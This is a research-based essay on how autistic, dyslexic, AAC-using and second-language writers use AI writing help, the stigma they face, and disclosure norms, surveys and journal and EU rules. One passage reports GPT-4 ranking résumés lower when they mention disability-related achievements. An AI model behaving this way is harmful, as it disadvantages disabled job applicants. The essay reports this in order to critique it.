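### What AI spares autistic writers

Part of the relief for autistic workers is that they can ask for help without a colleague finding out. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, invited 11 autistic adults to bring questions about communication problems at work. All 11 had trouble with unclear instructions. One said that asking for specifics made her look as if she needed hand-holding. Five said they had nobody to ask for advice on such problems, and five worried about privacy or had been hurt after telling people close to them. One woman no longer asked her husband because his reactions were "pretty hurtful".

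Each participant asked questions of two chatbots, one running on GPT-4 and one secretly operated by a person. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their intention to use it again at 6.0 on average, compared with 4.35 for the disguised human. These results can't show that they felt safer with a machine than with a person, because they thought both were machines. They mostly praised GPT-4's clear, structured and fast answers, while the human often asked follow-up questions that many found tiresome. In interviews, six participants said that being able to ask such questions in confidence was important to them, which is better evidence about judgment.

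A counselor who trains neurodivergent people for work then read the conversations. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was perfect, but some assumed a non-autistic reader. For example, it told people to "be approachable" without explaining how. She was more worried by the advice to embrace their unique qualities at work, because many autistic people have had problems for doing that. The participants wanted advice that let them manage alone, while she wanted advice that would not backfire. Jang and colleagues see this as an old disagreement about whether disabled people or professionals should decide what counts as help.

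*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger set of accounts, though one that is harder to check: 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr. People who described themselves as autistic wrote these posts about ChatGPT between January 2023 and September 2025. One worker wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only vague promises while users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note explaining that the worker's part of the system was functioning and asking the colleague to take over.

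*Masking* is autistic people's term for suppressing their natural behavior to fit in, which many find exhausting. One user found it refreshing not to have to mask with an AI, since it takes no offense at a matter-of-fact reply. But when autistic users have ChatGPT write a message to a colleague, it does the masking for them. Another user came to depend on this so much that they could not send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were talking to people through them, and called it "the ultimate masking", even though their conversations went well.

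Ma and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT successfully can do harm by convincing people that their natural voice is inadequate. That is plausible, but the posts they studied can't establish how often it happens. People post about experiences they feel strongly about, and the researchers reported themes, not the share of users who felt each way. Nobody verified that the users were autistic. Some users also rejected ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to their own voice, such as its environmental impact or its use of other people's work.

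### Dyslexic writers and people who type to speak

The closest study to a before-and-after comparison was small and used an old model. In early 2022, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *LaMPost*, gave 19 adults with dyslexia an email editor that could summarize their main points, rewrite a passage or suggest changes. Participants rated their usual experience of writing emails on a scale from 1 to 7, then used the editor for 25 minutes and rated that experience on the same scale.

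| Feeling | Usual emails | With the AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5.05 | 5.26 |
| Able to express themselves | 4.79 | 5.53 |
| Satisfied with what they wrote | 4.89 | 5.16 |

Ratings of self-expression rose most, a counterexample to the idea that AI always makes people lose their voice. One participant said he could look through the rewrites and pick the one closest to how he would speak. But the researchers collected the first ratings only as background, the study had only 19 participants, and they may have rated the tool generously because its designers were asking the questions.

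Seven of the dyslexic writers recalled a recipient misunderstanding an unclear email, and six recalled someone misreading their tone. One had only been explaining himself, but the recipients thought he was angry. AI could prevent some of these misunderstandings, though a recipient who misreads a confusing email isn't necessarily prejudiced against dyslexic people.

The researchers also told nine participants that the editor used AI and avoided mentioning AI to the other ten. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident, expressive or in control they felt. But with groups this small, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it would have missed a moderate dislike of AI help.

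Goodman and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2022 were not good enough for dyslexic writers. The editor invented details, including a patio that one man had never mentioned. It also offered up to 15 rewrites at once, which is hard on people who find reading tiring. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but checking their output still takes dyslexic writers more effort than it takes most people. One participant in the study, who could not tell a professional tone from a romantic one, said he would just accept whatever the tool offered.

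People with speech impairments who talk by typing may be unable to join a conversation without AI. They use *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC), such as an app that speaks or displays what they write. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) puts typical AAC speeds at 12–18 words a minute, compared with 125–185 for speech. A 30-word reply takes about 12 seconds to say and two minutes to type, by which time the others may have changed the subject.

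In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) try AI suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. The participants expected the suggestions to save time and physical and mental effort, but it was important to them that the phrases reflect their own style.

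One way to achieve that is to train a model on the person's own words. In *I, Robot?*, the lead researcher, who has used AAC full time for over a decade, recorded his conversations for seven months, trained a model on them and then used it every day for three months. It imitated his multicultural way of talking well. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes while he knew the app was saving his words, and he later deleted other expressions that he didn't want a machine to produce unprompted, so the model's language was more polite than his own. It also sometimes suggested sharing private details with the wrong people. This is one man's experience with a tool he designed for himself, but it shows that the pressure to sound acceptable doesn't have to come from a technology company.

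People may also keep using AI without feeling good about it, so regular use is not evidence of satisfaction. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled Americans, 17 of whom used generative AI. Alexander, who has mild dyslexia, liked getting a normal answer even when he typed in abbreviations and curse words. Emory, who has ADHD and a speech impairment, did not trust the tools but felt unable to do without them because of trouble finding work and adapting to the way employers expect people to talk. The researchers describe an "accessibility tax" of subscription fees, time spent checking the output and personal data handed over.

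### Being taken for a machine

In the posts that Ma and colleagues collected, an autistic user passes messages through ChatGPT "to sound less like an AI", apparently because people found the user's own direct style robotic. This may work with a colleague who wants a friendlier tone, but a reader who knows how chatbots write could correctly conclude that the user relied on AI.

Students whose writing gives that impression can face worse than an awkward conversation, as the autistic students falsely accused of using AI did. According to the International Center for Academic Integrity, Zhao, Cox and Chen found in 2025 that disabled students' main concern about AI was being wrongly accused over tools they had been actively encouraged to use. Britain's public funding for disabled students pays for some of these tools. A teacher often can't tell approved help from cheating by reading the text alone.

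Weinberg and colleagues cite research by Valencia in which users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) were wary of seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated replies. *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from AssistiveWare, which sells AAC software, also reports that AAC users are concerned about "undue judgment regarding authorship". A nurse suspected of having a chatbot write a letter can explain by phone, but someone who speaks only through an app has to explain through that same app, and a skeptical listener can doubt the explanation too.

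These accounts show that people expect such judgments and that some have experienced them. They don't show that AI has increased the total number of unfavorable judgments. An AAC user who no longer seems slow or uninterested, but now sometimes seems inauthentic, may be better or worse off depending on how often each judgment occurs and which hurts more.

### When explaining the AI reveals a disability

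Every option has a drawback for a writer who uses AI because of a disability, such as an employee with dyslexia who wants a chatbot to fix an email to a new manager.

| What the employee sends | What the manager learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | The spelling | Seeming careless |
| Corrected text, no note | Nothing | The manager finding out later |
| Corrected text, "I used AI" | The AI use | Seeming lazy |
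| Corrected text, "I used AI because I'm dyslexic" | The AI use and the dyslexia | Stigma |

No study appears to have measured how often people stay silent about using AI to avoid naming a disability, but the risk of naming one is well documented. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which disclosing an autism diagnosis at work had harmful consequences, and Jang and colleagues list bias, small everyday insults and threats to job security as risks. Ameri and colleagues' experiment suggests that the risk also depends on which condition the writer names.

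Software can also penalize people for disclosing a disability. Johnson and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when they included disability-related achievements, such as a leadership award or a scholarship, even though they listed more accomplishments than the résumés ranked above them.

A rule about AI use can reveal a writer's disability even if the writer says nothing. If a university bans AI in an assignment except as a disability accommodation, classmates who see a student using it can guess why. A dyslexic student wouldn't have to explain anything if everyone were allowed to use AI to correct spelling. Restrictions at work create the same problem, since asking for an exception can mean going directly to a supervisor. General permission would not stop readers from thinking less of people who use AI, but using it would no longer suggest that the writer has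 a disability.

A worker who privately tells ChatGPT that she is autistic and can't read her boss's tone avoids telling her boss, but she has still told the company that runs the chatbot. She may reasonably decide that a distant company is less dangerous than a boss who can fire her. The autistic workers valued the privacy of asking a machine, but several people in the focus groups worried about what AI companies do with their data.

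### Accommodation or pressure to conform

Some people see AI writing help as an accommodation, like glasses or a ramp. *AI, Language and the Right to Be Understood*, an essay in The EvoLLLution, is by a second-language English speaker whose colleague had announced that she would delete any email she believed AI had generated. The essayist used to pay a translator or proofreader and now gets similar help from AI, often for free. The essay argues that native speakers use editors without losing credibility, so a reader who accepts human proofreading but rejects AI is looking for an excuse to ignore the ideas, and that this stance "can border on discrimination". It extends the argument to students with autism or dyslexia.

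This is one of the few places where a writer describes readers' treatment of AI help as discrimination. The comparison with human help is weak, since readers in Weiss and colleagues' experiment also marked an applicant down for a friend's help. Human help may seem more acceptable only because letters rarely name the proofreaders who corrected them. The colleague's rule also applies to everyone, so it counts as discrimination only if the term includes uniform rules that fall hardest on the people who most need the help.

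Others see the same help as pressure to sound like the majority. Times Higher Education's *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem* argues that language discrimination comes from unequal structures that individuals can't remove by changing how they write. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a study of communication between autistic and non-autistic people, similarly objects that most AI communication aids help autistic people adapt to dominant norms and so "reinforce a deficit-oriented model of disability", in which the autistic person is the one who needs fixing. Adapting also may not work, since reviewers told Lepp and Smith that they had begun to read "ChatGPT style" as foreign.

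Both of these critics would still use AI. The Times Higher Education article proposes that university staff write in whatever language they prefer and that specialized bots translate for the readers. *NeuroBridge* uses an LLM to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating and see how their own behavior affects the conversation. The disagreement is mainly about who should have to adapt, and a chatbot can do that work for either party.

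Someone who needs the job usually can't wait for readers to change. Ms. Hall has no translation bot and doesn't plan to get one, and an autistic worker with a furious draft has to send something by five o'clock. This makes the argument for accommodation hard to resist in any single case. The harm critics describe builds up over many cases, as readers see less unpolished English and fewer blunt emails and become less used to both.

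To learn which changes writers want for themselves and which they accept only out of fear, researchers could ask them to mark the chatbot edits they would keep if no reader would think less of them for the original. The nurse would probably keep "I have worked in emergency care for six years", because it is what she was trying to say. Abdulrahman might restore his long sentences, and the worker with the vague colleague might send the first draft.

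## What writers disclose and what readers expect

The nurse still has to decide whether to tell Ms. Hall that she used a chatbot to fix her verbs. The nurse may consider this private, while Ms. Hall may feel entitled to know. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) tested whether people's views on disclosure depend on whether they imagine being the writer or the reader.

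### The same text from both sides

In August 2025, the researchers gave each of 727 American adults a *vignette*, a short description of an invented situation. Participants imagined either writing a text with AI or reading one that someone else had written with AI. The text was a cover letter, a personal statement for a school, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog post. The vignette said that no rule explicitly banned AI, and described how the writer had used it. Participants then judged, yes or no, whether disclosure was necessary. The researchers assigned the roles of reader and writer at random, so a difference between the two groups should come from the role and not from who was in each group.

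Averaged over all the cases, the published estimates imply that the odds of writers thinking disclosure necessary were about 50% lower than the odds for readers. They were 79.7% lower in one unusual case, where the writer made little effort, let the AI lead and could not have managed without it, yet used its text only as a reference. If 60% of readers had thought disclosure necessary in that case, about 23% of writers would have. Readers and writers hardly differed when the writer had a plan and steered the AI toward it.

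The table shows how each feature changed the odds of a yes, calculated from the same estimates. Numbers above 1 mean that disclosure seemed more necessary.

| What the vignette said about the writer | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Could have written something similar without AI | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Put in a lot of time and effort | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Steered the AI toward a clear plan | 0.29 | 1.36 |
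| Used much of the AI's text with few changes | 2.56 | 2.27 |

For readers, every factor except effort made a significant difference. For writers, only the last number is clearly different from 1. Fang and colleagues conclude that writers see more need to disclose when they have steered the AI, but 1.36 could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that steering reassures readers but doesn't have the same effect on writers.

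Effort may have mattered less than expected because the question was about a duty to disclose AI use, and a reader can think a writer lazy without thinking the writer has that duty. The kind of text made no significant difference either, though the study could have missed moderate effects of both effort and kind of text.

The result in the first row is awkward for second-language writers. The nurse steered the chatbot but, unlike her colleague, could not have written the same English alone. Readers who think like these participants would expect the nurse, but not her colleague, to disclose the same correction. However, no vignette mentioned a second language, and the study excluded people who were not proficient in English or had reading disabilities. The first row also relies on the definitions in the study's main text, and an appendix swaps the labels for this feature.

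### Why writers stay silent

Writers expect readers to think less of them, and the experiments suggest they are often right. One participant, imagining themselves as the writer, saw no need to disclose AI use because "the reader may be biased towards AI works". Another compared the AI to a friend who gives advice, and a third pointed out that no rule required disclosure.

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) gathers further reasons from earlier research. Writers may stay silent because they think nobody will notice, because the penalty for hiding AI use is light, or because few others disclose. They are also less likely to credit help from an AI than help from a person. Evidence on personality is mixed. One study found that it made no significant difference to whether people hid their AI use, while another found that some writers have personal rules about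 when to give credit. Fang and Lee collected no data of their own, so they can't say which reasons matter most. Writers with a disability may have another reason not to disclose, since explaining their AI use can reveal the disability.

Surveys seem to show that people expect more openness about AI use from others than from themselves. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 46% of 7,200 adults would not disclose AI use in work under their own name, while 54% thought others should. Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models, released its survey results on July 30, 2026, without saying how it had chosen the respondents.

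Even taken at face value, these numbers don't establish a double standard. If 46% would hide their AI use, up to 54% would not, and they could be the same 54% who want others to disclose. To establish one, Use.AI would have to publish how many respondents would hide their own use but want others to disclose theirs. The vignette study is better evidence because it compared similar people in the two roles.

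The same survey suggests that many people don't think they have anything to disclose. 69% said a text was theirs if they had given the instructions and approved the final version, and 74% said so if they had revised the AI's output. In a YouGov survey, 11% of Americans said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own, and among those under 30, 21% said so. Someone who believes that approving a text makes it theirs might have done the same thing and answered no.

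Readers want writers to disclose AI use, but many would react negatively to the disclosure. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of over 6,000 news readers in which 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose AI use. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans would react negatively if they learned that AI had been used to write an article they had found informative, while only 7% would like the article more.

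### Declared and undeclared use

Scientific papers allow a rough comparison between how often writers use AI and how often they disclose it. Caparelli Piochi lists two early examples in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. Researchers estimated that 9–16% of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 involved AI, but fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a 2023 survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts, and the reported disclosure rate was 14%.

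The gap between LLM use and disclosure looks larger in biology. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM help in 89% of biomedical papers by December 2025. The figures come from different sets of papers, and the higher one includes papers in which a chatbot polished only a few sentences, so many authors who didn't disclose LLM use may have broken no rule.

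The share of math preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Mathematicians may be using AI more, may be more willing to disclose it, or both, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Mathematicians mostly disclose AI help with the mathematics. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 preprints that appeared in two fields during one week in September.

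| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

If mathematicians use chatbots for their English about as much as other scientists do, most don't mention it. So mathematics is only partly an exception. It shows that a profession can change its habits within months, but not that people have become willing to admit a chatbot corrected their prose.

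Disclosure may also be less risky for a mathematician than for a job applicant. Other mathematicians can check a proof no matter who found it, but Ms. Hall can't check an applicant's "genuine passion for elder care" in the same way. A mathematician who credits an AI may be admired less for ingenuity, but the proof is no less valid.

Personal requests may help too. For each of the 152 papers, De Bie wrote to the authors, asking them to add a statement or thanking them for the one they had. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised the paper. Authors who disliked the request may not have answered.

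### When silence becomes suspect

If disclosing AI help lowers a writer's rating and staying silent does not, writers are penalized for being honest. In the earlier invented example, disclosure lowered the nurse's rating by 0.5 points and getting caught lowered it by 0.8, so silence was better for her unless Ms. Hall was likely to find out.

Applicants could still lose points for staying silent if Ms. Hall began to draw conclusions from silence. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants used a chatbot, and for each silent applicant she deducts 0.8 points multiplied by the chance that the applicant used one.

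| Users who disclose | Non-users who say they used no AI | Silent applicants who used AI | Points lost by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | None | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0.30 |
| 36 of 40 | None | 4 of 64 (6%) | 0.05 |
| 4 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 0.69 |

Silence becomes less suspicious as more AI users disclose, as the second row shows, because the applicants who remain silent are then mostly people who used no AI. An AI user who also stays silent does very well. In the third row, most non-users declare that they used no AI. This is the only case in which AI users lose more by staying silent than the 0.5 points they lose by disclosing.

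De Bie asks for such declarations, though only six of his 152 papers had one. If declarations became normal, the six non-users in the third row would each lose 0.69 points for saying nothing. An applicant who used AI could avoid the loss by falsely claiming that she hadn't. A second-language writer with a formal textbook style might make the same claim truthfully and not be believed.

Most readers don't seem to reason like this yet. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, people who heard nothing about AI rated the sender almost as if they were sure a person had written the message. The absence of AI from a letter can't mean anything to readers who haven't thought about AI.

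### What the rules require

Journals disagree about whether authors must disclose using AI to correct their English. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) compares their instructions. The American Economic Association wants authors to report AI used for "drafting or editing text", whereas the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. An author who used a chatbot only to fix grammar would have to tell the Association but apparently not the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

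*JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, asks authors who use AI to report the tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates they used it, which parts of the manuscript they used it on, and what it did there. The request covers help with revision and formatting as well as content.

Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, has not required authors to disclose AI-assisted copyediting of text that a person wrote. De Bie notes that authors often don't have to mention language editing, but recommends doing so anyway. He also reports that Springer told the editors of one journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors who used AI only to correct their language may then have to say so.

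Authors can easily miss journals' rules on AI use. Of the 50 top-ranked economics journals that Goldsmith-Pinkham checked, 34 had a policy only on their publisher's site and four had none that he could find. He also asks what decision a disclosure is supposed to help someone make. A reader who wants to repeat an analysis needs the software version, but knowing the version doesn't help an editor judge whether the author understands the argument.

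Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organizations and professionals to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The Next Web reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

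The nurse's letter falls outside this rule because she sends it to one employer. If she had a chatbot polish an article about hospital staffing for a newspaper, the paper could print it without a label as long as an editor reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it. Whether a label is required therefore depends more on whether someone takes responsibility for the text than on who worded it.

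### Proposed remedies

Many researchers want writers to say what the AI did, not just that they used it. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require this. He begins with his own example, saying that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, find words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. Fang and colleagues suggest that software could draft such statements from a record of how the writer used the AI, and remind writers to disclose, especially when the AI took the lead, but they tested neither idea.

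The vignettes support disclosing more detail, since readers cared how the writer had used the AI. In the disclosure experiments, however, even admitting to using AI for proofreading could lower trust. If a disclosure form also required the writer to say whether she could have written the letter without AI, she would have to reveal her weakest point.

*Giving the reason.* A writer could add that English is her second language or that she is dyslexic. This option has the least support of the four because nobody appears to have tested whether such reasons soften readers' judgments. It can also reveal something about the writer that the corrected text had hidden.

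If all applicants had to describe their AI use, even if they used none, Ms. Hall could no longer favor those who say nothing about it. If all ten letters carried the same note, it also wouldn't help her choose between them. The experience of mathematicians suggests that such a norm can spread quickly, but there is no evidence yet on whether those who disclose fare worse. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, making disclosure mandatory did not remove the penalty for it. If only honest applicants obeyed the rule, it would leave them worse off.

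One proposal is to exempt language help from disclosure, so that second-language and dyslexic writers aren't penalized for admitting that AI corrected their writing. Of the four proposals, this one would help the nurse most, as long as Ms. Hall doesn't find out and feel deceived.

It is hard to decide where language help ends. Even AI that only polishes a finished text can change how readers see the writer, and a detector may flag the result. An author who relied on the exemption could therefore still be accused. A journal could reduce that risk by stating which edits it exempts and accepting an earlier draft as evidence. No study appears to have compared how second-language authors fare at journals with and without an exemption.
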